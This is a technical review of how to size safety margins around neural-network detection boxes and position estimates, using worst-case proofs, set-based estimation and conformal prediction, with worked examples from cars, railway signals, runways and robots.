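A motion planner, the software that chooses a vehicle's path, treats the space outside the detection boxes as empty. If a box covers only part of a car, the planner may steer into the rest. Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, calculated how much to enlarge a box to rule this out. They consider upright rectangular boxes in a camera image and assume that every predicted box overlaps the true one with an IoU of at least a. Scaling the predicted box about its centre by

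k = (2 − a) / a

then always covers the true box. The factor is 3 for a = 0.5 and 1.5 for a = 0.8. The proof has four steps:

1. Call the overlap of the two boxes I. Its area is at least a fraction a of the combined area of the boxes, which cannot be smaller than the true box. I therefore covers at least a fraction a of the true box.
2. I is an upright rectangle inside the true box, so the fraction of the area it covers is the fraction of the width times the fraction of the height. Neither can exceed 1, so each must be at least a.
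3. Let the true box have width g and I have width i. In the worst position, I touches one side of the true box and leaves a strip of width g − i uncovered on the other. To reach the far side, its half-width must grow from i/2 to i/2 + (g − i), which is a factor of 2g/i − 1. Since i is at least a × g, this factor is at most 2/a − 1, or (2 − a)/a. The same holds for the height.
4. The software enlarges the predicted box, not I, but the predicted box contains I. This means that their half-widths differ by at least the distance between their centres. Scaling both boxes by k multiplies the difference by k and leaves the centres where they are, so the enlarged prediction contains the enlarged I, which contains the true box.

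No smaller factor covers every case. Suppose a car is 100 pixels wide in the image, and the predicted box has the correct height but covers only the left 50 pixels. The IoU is 0.5. The centre of the predicted box is 75 pixels from the car's right edge and its half-width is 25 pixels, so the box must be scaled by a factor of 3 to reach that edge.

Nothing indicates which side of a box falls short, so the software has to enlarge every box in all directions. At a factor of 3, a perfectly detected car that is 1.8 m wide and parked beside a lane would seem to extend 1.8 m into it, half the width of a US freeway lane. Enlarging boxes can also distort distance estimates, because some systems calculate distance from the bottom edge of the box, assuming a flat road. With a camera 1.5 m above the road, tripling the height of the box would make a car 1.5 m tall and 30 m away appear to be 15 m away.

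### The proven factor and the observed one

Schuster and colleagues compared their factor with the errors of YOLOv5s, a small standard detector they trained on images from the CARLA driving simulator. For each car in the training images whose box met a given IoU threshold, they measured how much wider the box would have to be to cover the car.

| Minimum IoU | Proven factor | Largest observed | Mean observed | Mean plus six standard deviations |
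|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19.00 | 4.40 | 1.08 | 2.14 |
| 0.2 | 9.00 | 2.36 | 1.08 | 1.86 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.26 | 1.08 | 1.78 |
| 0.7 | 1.86 | 1.59 | 1.06 | 1.52 |
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.02 | 1.20 |

Most boxes needed almost no enlargement. At an IoU of at least 0.5, the mean factor was 1.08, but the largest was 2.26, about ten standard deviations above the mean. A margin of six standard deviations would have left part of that car uncovered, although it would fail about once in a billion times if the factors were normally distributed. The proven factor covers such cases, but it also makes the box around every well-detected car three times as wide.

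*Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021), an earlier proposal by three of the same researchers, uses the largest enlargement that any training image required, which in its example is 1.9 times the width and 1.2 times the height. This gives smaller boxes, but it relies on new images resembling the training images. Margins calibrated on held-out data have the same problem.

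The proven factor also depends on the IoU never falling below the threshold, which is an empirical claim. In the CARLA data, this claim is false for a threshold of 0.5. When Schuster and colleagues lowered the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1, the largest observed factor rose from 2.36 to 4.40. At least one car in the training images therefore had a box with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.2, and tripling the size of that box would not have covered the car. The box may have belonged to a neighbouring car, but part of this car would still have been uncovered. A threshold of 0.1 would include this box but require a factor of 19. No factor helps with an undetected object, because it has no box to enlarge.

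Engineers can prove a limited form of the IoU claim, for one network and small changes to one image. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, use existing verification tools to calculate how far each edge of the predicted box can move when the image changes slightly. The IoU rises whenever an edge moves towards its true position, so the lowest IoU occurs with every edge at one end of its range, which leaves 16 combinations to check. *COMMIT* (2024) derives a similar lower limit for 3D boxes from limits on their position, size and rotation.

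Cohen and colleagues tested their method on 40 synthetic images of a runway in Reykjavík in clear weather, using a small network. The noise changed each pixel by at most 0.002. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about half a grey level in an ordinary image. Such a proof covers only images very close to the tested one, so it cannot rule out a low IoU on a new scene. The verification tools also do not yet scale to large networks.

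### Splitting the margin with the planner

Planners usually keep some distance from every box, and Schuster and colleagues calculated how much of the enlargement this buffer can replace. If the planner adds a buffer X on each side of a predicted box of width W, the perception software needs a factor of only

k − 2X / W

or 1 if the result is smaller. A fixed buffer replaces less of the factor for wide objects, so the software has to allow for the widest possible car. German law allows cars up to 2.5 m wide and 7 m long. Seen diagonally, such a car is 7.43 m across, and a buffer of 0.5 m lowers the factor only from 3 to 3 − 1/7.43 = 2.87. This is slightly too cautious. In the case that requires a factor of 3, the predicted box is only half as wide as the car, and using its real width would give 2.73.

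The buffer therefore does little to make up for poor boxes. To replace the enlargement completely, it would have to be 7.43 m wide at an IoU of 0.5, compared with 0.82 m at an IoU of 0.9. Improving the detector reduces the total margin far more than moving margin from one part of the software to another.

The calculation still matters because different teams often build perception and planning. If the perception team enlarges boxes by the full factor and the planning team adds 0.5 m for the same errors, they count part of the margin twice. A margin that is too small is dangerous. Suppose a predicted box covers only the left 0.9 m of a car that is 1.8 m wide, and the perception team leaves it unchanged because the planner adds a 0.5 m buffer. The planner then treats the space occupied by the last 0.4 m of the car as free. The planning team may also have intended the buffer for steering errors,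 and a steering error of 0.3 m would use up part of the same 0.5 m. Both teams therefore have to agree on which errors each margin covers.

### Boxes in three dimensions

Schuster and colleagues left 3D boxes for later work. Their proof extends directly to 3D boxes that point in the same direction as the real object. The overlap's share of the volume is then the product of three fractions instead of two. Each fraction must still be at least a, so the factor is the same. The proof fails if the headings differ, because the overlap is no longer a box parallel to the true one.

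An earlier approach handles heading by limiting each kind of error separately. *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* (2020) enlarges a box enough to contain the real object under any permitted combination of errors. For example, if the sine and cosine of the predicted heading are each within 0.1 of the truth, the heading is less than 10° off. For a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, a box that allows for 10° must be about 4.74 m long and 2.55 m wide, and larger still if position or size errors are possible.

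The paper also identifies a problem in the software that runs after the network. Detectors usually propose several overlapping boxes for each object, and a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the one with the highest score and deletes the others. This may delete the box for which the proof holds and keep one for which it does not. The paper replaces this step with non-max-inclusion, after which at least one remaining box still contains the whole object. An enlargement proof for any detector has to apply to the boxes that the planner receives.

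More recent work on 3D boxes has focused on measuring the problem. Scores like the one Liao and colleagues proposed help developers choose or retrain a detector, but they do not provide an enlargement factor that always works.

### Intersecting what each sensor allows

Set-based estimation applies assumed worst-case limits to a state that changes over time. The software keeps a set of all the states possible under these limits. It moves this set forward using the slowest and fastest possible motion, and when a measurement arrives, it keeps only the states that the measurement also allows.

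Suppose a train's front end is between 78 m and 82 m past a balise, and the train travels between 20 m and 22 m in the next second. The front end must then be between 98 m and 104 m past the balise. A position sensor with a maximum error of 2 m now reports 105 m, so the front end must also be between 103 m and 107 m. Only positions from 103 m to 104 m satisfy both conditions, so the interval shrinks from 6 m to 1 m.

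If the sensor had reported 108 m, the front end would have to be between 106 m and 110 m, and no position would satisfy both conditions. At least one limit would therefore have to be wrong, but the check would not show whether the fault was in the starting interval, the assumed speed or the sensor's maximum error. It resembles the check that Valentin and colleagues used for runway corners, but needs no error distribution or alarm threshold.

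A non-empty intersection does not prove that the sensors are within their limits. Suppose the front end is at 101 m and the sensor reports 105 m. The error is 4 m, twice the sensor's limit, but the software still computes an interval from 103 m to 104 m, which looks precise but does not contain the front end. The intersection here becomes empty only if the sensor is wrong by more than 5 m, so errors between 2 m and 5 m go undetected. A very narrow intersection can be a sign of trouble, because it may mean that the sensors barely agree.

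The mistake also affects later estimates. If the train travels 21 m in the next second, its front end is at 122 m, but the software predicts an interval from 123 m to 126 m. An accurate reading of 122 m, with the same 2 m limit, narrows this to between 123 m and 124 m, which still excludes the front end. A reading of 120.5 m would be within the sensor's limit but would leave an empty set, which might lead engineers to suspect that reading instead of the earlier one.

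### Continuing after a contradiction

When the intersection is empty, the train still needs an envelope. One option is to widen the limits until the intersection is no longer empty. In the example with a reading of 108 m, raising the sensor's limit from 2 m to 4 m is just enough, but it leaves 104 m as the only possible position, so the interval would have no width just after the software had proved that something was wrong. *Set-Membership Localization via Range Measurements* (2026) therefore calculates the smallest widening that leaves room for a ball of a chosen radius. In its simulations, distance errors stayed within the assumed 2% with a probability of 0.9 but could otherwise reach 50%. Whenever the software had to widen the limits, at least one of them had been wrong, but widening them does not guarantee that the set contains the true position.

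A second option is to plan for a certain number of wrong measurements. *Contractor Filters* (Rohou, 2026) uses a relaxed intersection, which keeps every state that satisfies all but a fixed number of the measurements. Suppose three sources place a train between 98 m and 104 m, between 103 m and 107 m, and between 99 m and 102 m. No position fits all three. If at most one source can be wrong, the train must be where at least two agree, either between 99 m and 102 m or between 103 m and 104 m. The software has to treat both stretches as possible. The guarantee depends on the assumption that no more than one source is wrong at a time, which may fail if two sources share a map or a camera.

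Rohou tested the method in simulations of a robot that located itself from distances to beacons or from the terrain. The calculated sets contained the true position in every test. A particle filter became less reliable when the measurements had a persistent bias or the terrain was repetitive. Such a filter, like the one Löffler and Bengtsson used for trains, follows a limited number of weighted guesses and can lose the right one. The set keeps every possibility until later measurements exclude it, which would be useful at a junction, where a train could be on either of two tracks.

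Worst-case bounds take extra computation and come out wider than necessary. The overlap of two intervals on a line is always another interval, but sets in several dimensions soon take on complicated shapes. Most software replaces these sets with a box or ellipsoid that contains them. Each replacement adds some impossible states, which can accumulate. Rohou's method reduces this excess by storing the constraints and calculating an explicit shape only when the software needs one.

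### Worst-case limits for lidar and cameras

Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical LiDAR-Inertial Odometry With On-Manifold Deterministic Protection Level*, use set-based estimation on robots with lidar and an inertial sensor. They set limits on the distance and direction errors of each laser point using the manufacturer's specifications and separate calibration measurements, which they enlarge by a fixed factor. The software matches each scan to a map it has built and calculates how far errors within those limits could shift the matched position. It intersects the resulting set of possible positions with the set predicted from the inertial sensor. The final ellipsoid serves as a protection level with no probability attached.

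On public recordings from a wheeled robot and a drone, the ellipsoid contained the true position at every moment tested. PALoc, a probabilistic method, gave bounds meant to hold 99.73% of the time, but even at the best of the three noise settings tried, they held on average 74% of the time on the wheeled robot's recordings and 47% on the drone's. In indoor tests, the bounds from two of PALoc's settings also held 100% of the time, but the narrower of the two gave intervals averaging 3.4 m in length, against 1.8 m for Zhu and colleagues' intervals. Typical position errors in these tests were between 0.2 m and 0.4 m.

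The perfect results depend on a separate safeguard. Lidar scans look almost the same all along a long corridor, so the matching software can settle on the wrong position. The calculated effect of point errors does not include this mistake. When Zhu and colleagues switched off detection of such surroundings, the ellipsoid contained the true position 0% of the time in a long corridor and 0.5% of the time in a sequence called Laurel Caverns. With detection on, the software ignores the lidar in any direction where the surroundings do not determine the position, and keeps the wider prediction from the inertial sensor. A train that used lidar in a tunnel would need the same safeguard.

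Zhu and colleagues' guarantee holds only while the sensor errors stay within the chosen limits. They also simplify some of the geometry. They estimate the resulting errors by random sampling, which may miss the worst case, and then add a safety factor.

Setting a maximum error is harder for a neural network, because it has no manufacturer's specification. Niknejad, Sankar and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Model Predictive Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles with Perception-based Observers*, trained a network to locate a small robot from an overhead camera in a 2 m by 2 m area. After correcting for bias, they assumed maximum errors of about 5 cm in one direction and 7 cm in the other. These limits contain 95% of the errors on 200 test images, so about ten errors exceed the assumed maximum. At the camera's 30 images a second, that rate would put more than one error over the maximum every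 second.

Niknejad and colleagues feed the network's output into a filter with fixed settings instead of intersecting sets, and calculate how far its estimate can drift if every error stays within the limits. In one experiment, their controller had a 27% lower combined cost for tracking error and control effort than one designed for Gaussian errors. In a separate simulation, they drew sensor errors from a heavy-tailed distribution that puts about 24% of errors outside the assumed limits. The estimates still stayed close to the true state, which suggests that the filter is robust, but the worst-case proof does not apply to that simulation.

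Other researchers accept that the limits on a network's errors will sometimes fail. *Uncertainty Quantification for Visual Object Pose Estimation* (2025) starts with a network that finds known points on an object in a camera image, and assumes error limits that hold with high probability. Each limit defines a cone of possible positions in space for that point. The method keeps only the object positions and orientations that place every point inside its cone. A point that the network fails to find has no error limit, so it does not rule out any positions or orientations.

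*Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) draws a disk around each detected point in the image. It then uses a set defined by Yang and Pavone, which contains every position and orientation that places all the points inside their disks. The method sizes the disks by conformal prediction so that, for example, every disk contains its true point in at least 90% of images. In those images, the set also contains the object's true position and orientation. If the set is empty, at least one disk must be wrong, which can happen in at most 10% of images. The software can therefore treat an empty set as a sign of an unreliable prediction, but the set may look normal even when a disk is wrong.

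## Margins calibrated on held-out data

Conformal prediction sets the size of the disks in the spacecraft method, and it needs neither a known error distribution nor a maximum error. Engineers measure a trained network's errors on a calibration set, rank them, and use one of the largest as the margin. The most common version, split conformal prediction, divides the labelled data into one part for training and another for calibration. It works with any network and requires no retraining.

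### Why ranking gives a guarantee

Engineers first choose an allowed failure rate α, such as 0.2. They then take four steps:

1. Run the trained network on n calibration cases that played no part in its training.
2. Give each case a score that grows with the error, such as the distance by which the network placed the car ahead too far away.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and pick the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
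4. Apply that score as a margin to every new estimate.

Suppose there are nine calibration cases, and the network overstated the distance by 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5 m. For α = 0.2 the rank is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the margin is the eighth-smallest error, 1.8 m. When the network estimates that a car is 40 m ahead, the planner treats it as 38.2 m away.

Nothing distinguishes a tenth case from the other nine in advance if it comes from the same conditions, so its error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It exceeds 1.8 m only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 2 in 10, exactly the allowed rate. This result does not depend on the shape of the error distribution. If the largest calibration error were 350 m instead of 3.5 m, the margin and the probability would stay the same. The result does depend on exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling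 the calibration cases and the new case together would not change their joint distribution. The section on missed objects and changed conditions covers what happens when that assumption fails.

The "+ 1" in the rank accounts for the new case, whose error will exceed the largest of the nine calibration errors one time in ten. If no two errors are equal, the average coverage is at most 1/(n + 1) above the target. With 999 cases and α = 0.1, it lies between 90% and 90.1%, so the method wastes very little margin on average.

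### How many cases a small failure rate needs

With the same nine cases and α = 0.05, the rank is 10 × 0.95 = 9.5, which rounds up to 10. There is no tenth error, so only an infinite margin would keep the guarantee. A finite margin requires a rank of at most n:

(n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n, which rearranges to n ≥ 1/α − 1.

| Allowed failure rate | Fewest calibration cases |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 99 |
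| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 |
| 1 in a million | 999,999 |
| 1 in 10 million | 9,999,999 |

Each case needs a trustworthy label. Collecting a million images at one every five seconds would take almost 1,400 hours of video, and many of the images would show nearly the same scene.

With only the minimum number of calibration cases, the margin is the largest error in the set, so it is unstable. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) describes how far the coverage from one calibration set can stray from the average. With 999 cases and α = 0.1, the standard deviation is just under 1 percentage point, so nearly every set gives coverage between 88% and 92%. With 999,999 cases and an allowed failure rate of one in a million, the failure rate is right on average, but about one calibration set in seven gives a margin that fails more than twice as often as allowed. A manufacturer would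 typically calibrate once and install the same margin in every vehicle, so one unlucky set would affect the whole fleet.

Pasche and colleagues propose extrapolating beyond the data with extreme value theory, which Trilles and colleagues also suggested for satellite errors. They fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard curve for the tail of a distribution, to the calibration errors above a high threshold u. If a share p of the errors lies above u, the estimated margin is

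u + (σ/ξ) × [(p/α)^ξ − 1]

where σ is the scale of the tail and ξ describes how heavy it is. Suppose 100 of 10,000 calibration errors exceed 2 m, the scale is 0.5 m and the allowed rate is one in a million. The margin is 15.3 m if ξ is 0.2, but 9.6 m if ξ is 0.1. A fit to 100 errors leaves an uncertainty of about 0.1 in ξ, so the data could hardly tell these two margins apart.

To allow for this, the method uses the upper end of a confidence interval around the estimate and splits the allowed failure rate between the estimate and the interval. If the allowed rate is one in a million, the interval may be wrong only about once in two million times. The guarantee holds only if the interval is that reliable, which depends on the tail following the fitted curve. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), a review, likewise describes the method's coverage as holding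 under certain assumptions and for large samples. Pasche and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and flood forecasts, where large errors may follow a smoother pattern than those of a camera that mistakes one object for another.

### One margin or four

Each of the four sides of a detection box has its own error. If the box must contain the whole object, the error on a side is the distance the object extends past it, and it is negative if the object stops short of that side.

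One method sets a separate margin for each side of the box. If each of the four margins fails in at most α/4 of cases, the share of cases with any failure is at most α. This Bonferroni correction is often too cautious because several sides fail together when a box is too small all round, and the correction counts each failure separately. It also needs four times as many calibration cases as a single margin, or about four million for a failure rate of one in a million.

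Another method scores each box by its largest side error, ranks those scores and adds the resulting margin to all four sides. It needs no correction, but it also enlarges sides that rarely fall short. Neither method is always better, as Mukama, Messoudi and colleagues (2024) found in *Copula-based conformal prediction for object detection*. They also tested copulas, functions that describe how often the errors on different sides are large together. This lets the software choose four different margins without treating the sides as if they always failed separately. The sizes they report for BDD100K, a large set of US driving images, work out at roughly these margins per side, in pixels:

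| Target coverage | Separate margins | Single margin | Best copula method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11.1 | 9.7 | 9.4 |
| 90% | 17.8 | 15.7 | 15.3 |
| 95% | 27.5 | 25.2 | 25.0 |
| 99% | 56.1 | 57.3 | 54.5 |

The single margin is smaller than the separate ones at target coverages up to 95% and slightly larger at 99%. The target coverage affects margin size far more than the method does. Going from 90% to 99% more than triples every margin, whereas separate margins would grow by only about a third if the errors followed a bell curve. On KITTI, a much smaller dataset, the standard deviation of the results between runs at 99% was about as large as their average.

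Engineers also have to choose between margins in pixels and margins in proportion to the box. Adding 10 pixels on each side widens a distant signal's box from 12 pixels to 32, but widens a nearby signal's 120-pixel box by only 17%. Adding 20% on each side widens the distant box by about 5 pixels and the nearby one by 48. De Grancey, Adam and colleagues (2022), in *Object Detection With Probabilistic Guarantees*, studied pedestrians seen from vehicles and preferred pixel margins because proportional ones became too large around people close to the camera.

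### Railway signals in France

High-speed lines display signals in the cab, but drivers on many secondary French lines still have to read signals beside the track. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023), by a group that included SNCF researchers, tested whether conformal margins could make automatic detection of these signals more reliable. A detector would first draw a box around the signal, and other software would then check the box's location and read the signal. A box that cut off part of the signal could leave out the lamp needed to read it.

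The group took images from 41 online videos filmed from train cabs, averaging 1.5 hours. To find useful frames, they ran an existing detector at a low confidence threshold and kept detections at least 5 seconds apart. They then labelled every visible signal by hand, which gave 3,414 images with 3,508 signals, in varied weather and light. Selecting frames this way may make the dataset easier than a real journey, because it excludes frames in which the detector detected nothing.

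Andéol and colleagues calibrated margins for three pretrained detectors, YOLOv5m, DETR-ResNet50 and DiffusionDet, on 1,914 railway images and tested them on 1,500. They also fine-tuned the first two on 1,414 of the images, leaving 1,000 for calibration and 1,000 for testing. They tried to fine-tune DiffusionDet too, but failed. The allowed failure rate was always 10%.

In the first set of experiments, the guarantee covered only signals that the detector had found, meaning those that overlapped a predicted box with an IoU of at least 0.3. The table gives the average stretch, which is the square root of the ratio of the enlarged box's area to the original area. A stretch of 2 doubles a box's width and height and quadruples its area.

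| Margin | YOLOv5m | DETR | DiffusionDet | YOLOv5m, further trained | DETR, further trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, pixels | 1.35 | 1.81 | 1.53 | 1.33 | 1.61 |
| Single, proportional | 1.45 | 1.68 | 1.53 | 1.35 | 1.70 |
| Separate, pixels | 1.45 | 1.96 | 1.88 | 1.34 | 1.69 |
| Separate, proportional | 1.56 | 1.74 | 1.69 | 1.36 | 1.70 |

The boxes grew by a factor of 1.3 to 2, and the single margins were usually smaller. The enlarged boxes covered 92% to 100% of the detected signals in the test images, more than the 90% target. The Bonferroni correction explains the surplus for separate margins, but not why DETR reached 99% with a single margin, when its coverage should have been close to 90%. The calibration and test signals may have differed.

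YOLOv5m seems best here because it reported few boxes and placed them accurately. Signals that it missed did not count.

### Guarantees over whole images

The second set of experiments counted every signal in an image, whether or not the detector had found it. Andéol and colleagues compared three criteria:

- **Strict coverage:** in 90% of images, the enlarged boxes together cover at least three-quarters of the signals completely.
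- **Box coverage:** the share of signals not completely covered is at most 10%, averaged over images.
- **Pixel coverage:** the share of a signal's area left uncovered is at most 10%, averaged over signals and images.

Strict coverage either holds or fails in each image, so ordinary conformal prediction can handle it. The other two criteria are average shares and need conformal risk control, which extends the ranking argument to any loss that lies between 0 and some maximum B and never rises as the margin grows. If L_i(λ) is the loss on calibration case i with margin λ, the method picks the smallest λ for which

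[L₁(λ) + L₂(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + B] / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new case is then at most α. The added B accounts for the unseen case, whose loss is at most B. If the loss is 1 when the margin fails and 0 when it holds, the formula gives the same margin as ranking. For the nine distance errors and α = 0.2, it allows one failure and again picks 1.8 m. The sample-size limit also carries over, and Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) state it as α ≥ B/(n + 1) in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*.

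The losses for the railway images range from 0 to 1. The table lists the average stretch for pixel margins first, then for proportional margins.

| Detector | Strict coverage | Box coverage | Pixel coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m | Unattainable | Unattainable | Unattainable |
| DETR | Unattainable | Unattainable | Unattainable |
| DiffusionDet | 9.8 / 9.7 | 3.2 / 2.5 | 1.6 / 1.6 |
| YOLOv5m, further trained | 26.0 / 22.8 | 13.1 / 13.9 | 12.3 / 13.2 |
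| DETR, further trained | 7.7 / 10.0 | 3.4 / 2.8 | 2.2 / 2.1 |

For two of the three original detectors, no margin met any criterion, because the detectors returned no box on too many images. An image that contains a signal but gets no box has a loss of 1 at every margin. With 1,914 calibration images and α = 0.1, the losses can total at most 0.1 × 1,915 − 1 = 190.5, so 191 such images make the guarantee impossible. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold would produce more boxes, and the section on missed objects covers methods that calibrate this threshold.

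DiffusionDet was the most accurate detector before margins were added, but its boxes had to be stretched by a factor of 9.8 for strict coverage. A signal box 20 pixels wide would become almost 200 pixels wide in an image 1,280 pixels across. Andéol and colleagues judged such boxes unusable. The margin has to be this large because a box around one signal may need to reach another that the detector missed. The missed signal then counts as covered, although the software has no box for it.

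Pixel coverage needed a stretch of only 1.6, but it is a weaker guarantee. A loss of 10% could mean that the boxes cut a thin strip off every signal, or that they miss one signal in ten entirely. Only the first case might be harmless to a train. None of the three criteria limits false alarms.

On the test images, DiffusionDet and the further-trained YOLOv5m came within a percentage point of the targets, which were an average loss of 10% and strict coverage in 90% of images. DETR missed both, with an average loss of 12% and strict coverage in 87% of images. Chance variation in the calibration set can cause a miss, but with 1,000 images the miss is usually smaller than 3 points.

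These results apply to new images from the same 41 lines. For a guarantee about a line the detector has never seen, each line would count as one case, and 41 cases cannot support a failure rate below 1 in 42, or 2.4%. Andéol and colleagues think conformal prediction alone is unlikely to reach risk levels low enough for railway use, and recommend larger datasets, better detectors and conformal methods designed for the task.

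A follow-up, *Sequential Conformal Risk Control for Safe Railway Signaling Detection* (Andéol and Masséna, 2025), applied the newer framework of Andéol, Mossina and colleagues to the signals. The framework uses a single calibration set to choose first the confidence threshold, then the box margin and the set of possible classes. It can therefore account for errors at every stage of detection, whereas the 2023 study calibrated only the margins and kept the threshold at 0.3.

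### Runways and road scenes

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) shows how much ordinary detection scores can miss. It covers the detector that finds the runway in a camera landing system, before another network locates the corners in the cropped image. The detector's box has to contain the whole runway, because the calculated position becomes unreliable if fewer than three corners are visible.

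They trained two small YOLO detectors on 11,546 synthetic images and tested the margins on part of a separate set of 2,315 real and synthetic images. The detectors scored 96.9% and 98.1% on average precision, the usual measure. When a detection counted only if the box contained the whole runway, the scores fell to 0.8% and 1.3%, because nearly every box was well placed but cut off a little of the runway.

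With an allowed failure rate of 30% and a separate margin for each side, the enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 73.9% to 77.1% of cases. The margins averaged 7 to 12 pixels, a stretch of 1.11 to 1.16, and the stricter score rose to between 53% and 57%. The largest margins were on the left, at 10 to 18 pixels, and the smallest at the top, at 3 to 8 pixels, so a single margin would have wasted space above the runway. But a landing system would need a far lower failure rate, and the BDD100K figures suggest that the margins would have to grow quickly to achieve that.

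The railway and runway margins do not depend on how difficult an image is. In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to estimate a standard deviation for each side of a box. They divided each error by its estimated standard deviation, then ranked the resulting scores. An error of 2 pixels with a standard deviation of 1 and an error of 8 pixels with a standard deviation of 4 both score 2. If the score chosen from the ranking is 2.5, the margin is 2.5 pixels where the estimated standard deviation is 1 and 10 pixels where it is 4.

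They compared these scaled margins with fixed ones on three road datasets, across 100 random splits into calibration and test cases. The IoU in the table measures how closely the enlarged box fits the object.

| Dataset | Coverage, fixed | Coverage, scaled | IoU, fixed | IoU, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 75% | 72% | 75.0% | 80.4% |
| BDD | 74% | 72% | 43.2% | 46.2% |
| CODA | 72% | 70% | 44.8% | 50.6% |

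Each side of a box was allowed to fail 10% of the time, so the guarantee for all four sides together was only 60%. Coverage exceeded that with both kinds of margin. The scaled boxes fitted more closely, partly because they covered slightly fewer objects. With scaling, a score that penalizes both wide margins and failures still improved by 8% to 18%, so the closer fit did not come only from lower coverage.

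Ries and colleagues applied a detector trained only on BDD images to CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes. Coverage still held because they calibrated the margins on CODA. The guarantee requires calibration cases that resemble the new ones, but the training images can be different.

### Coverage on average

Conformal prediction guarantees that the margin would hold in at least a share 1 − α of cases if the whole procedure were repeated many times, each time collecting a new calibration set, setting the margin and applying it to one new case. It does not guarantee this rate for any particular scene, object type or distance.

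If 5% of objects are more than 200 m away, a 95% margin could fail for every one of them without breaking the guarantee. The errors of Dominguez Sanchez and colleagues' railway detector grew sharply with distance, so a single margin on distance would tend to fail in this way. It would then fail for the distant objects that a train has to react to in order to stop in time.

No method can guarantee useful margins for every individual input without further assumptions. The same camera image almost never occurs twice, so there are no other errors on that image to rank. Scaled margins help if the network's estimated uncertainty is larger where its errors are larger, but the guarantee still holds only on average. If the network is overconfident about distant pedestrians, their margins will be too small, and larger margins elsewhere can hide this in the overall coverage rate.

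Engineers can guarantee coverage for groups of cases by calibrating each group separately. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) used conformal risk control to set a detector's confidence threshold, allowing it to miss 20% of objects in photographs of traffic in fog, rain, snow and sand. With one threshold for all conditions, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog, while separate thresholds kept the miss rate between 18.8% and 19.4% in every condition. However, a car has to identify the weather to use separate thresholds, and the camera-based weather estimators they tried did not reliably detect fog.

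Using groups also multiplies the amount of data needed. Eight object classes, four kinds of weather and three distance ranges make 96 groups. At a failure rate of 1%, each group needs at least 99 cases, or about 9,500 in total. At a failure rate of one in a million, the total is about 96 million. Rare groups, such as cyclists in fog, are the hardest to fill. Ries and colleagues cite a recommendation of about 1,000 cases per class for stable margins, and some classes in their datasets had fewer.

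Calibrating by class raises another problem, because the software does not know an object's true class when it needs the margin. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction*, by Timans, Straehle and colleagues, first uses conformal prediction to build a set of classes that contains the true one with a probability of at least 99%. If the set contains "pedestrian" and "cyclist", the software applies the larger of the two margins. Multiplying the 99% by a 90% guarantee for the box gives a joint guarantee of 89.1% for each class. Taylor and colleagues report that, on everyday images, the boxes reached 88% coverage against a target of 90%, compared with 21% for the uncertainty estimated by an ensemble of networks.

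Ries and colleagues question multiplying the class and box guarantees, which treats the two kinds of error as independent. Distance, poor image quality and hidden parts make both more likely, so they tend to occur on the same objects. That makes the product cautious, because fewer objects then have at least one error. In their test on KITTI, with 1% error allowed for the class and 5% for each side of the box, the joint guarantee was 79% and the measured box coverage was 88%. The average IoU was 59% with fixed margins and 70% with scaled ones. They did not run the method on BDD or CODA, where the detector was less sure of the classes and the larger class sets would have made the boxes too wide.

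## Missed objects and changed conditions

Margins enlarge the boxes that a detector draws, so they cannot protect an object the detector misses, as the railway-signal study found with two of its detectors. Margins can also fail when the road differs from the calibration images, because the ranking argument relies on both coming from the same conditions. The two problems often occur together, since detectors miss more objects in darkness and fog.

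### Calibrating the threshold before the margins

Lowering the confidence threshold recovers some of the missed objects. Sequential conformal risk control (SeqCRC), a 2025 framework by Andéol and colleagues, calibrates this threshold first and then reuses the same images to calibrate the box margins and the sets of possible classes.

Using the images twice creates a difficulty. The threshold already suits the calibration images, so a new image is no longer interchangeable with them when the software sets the margins. Separate images for each step would avoid this but require more labels. SeqCRC computes two thresholds instead:

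1. Give each calibration image a loss for missing boxes. The strict loss is 1 if the detector keeps fewer boxes than the image has objects, and 0 otherwise. A milder loss is the shortfall as a share of the objects, so four boxes for five objects give 0.2.
2. Add up the losses, add 1 for the unseen image, and divide by n + 1. The cautious threshold is the highest one that keeps the result within the allowed rate.
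3. Repeat the calculation but add 0 for the unseen image. This gives the optimistic threshold, which is slightly higher and keeps slightly fewer boxes.
4. Set the box margins and class sets by ordinary conformal risk control, using the boxes that pass the optimistic threshold.
5. On new images, apply the cautious threshold with those margins and class sets.

With 2,500 calibration images, the strict loss and an allowed rate of 2%, the losses plus the added value can total at most 50.02. The cautious threshold can therefore leave at most 49 of the images with too few boxes, and the optimistic threshold at most 50.

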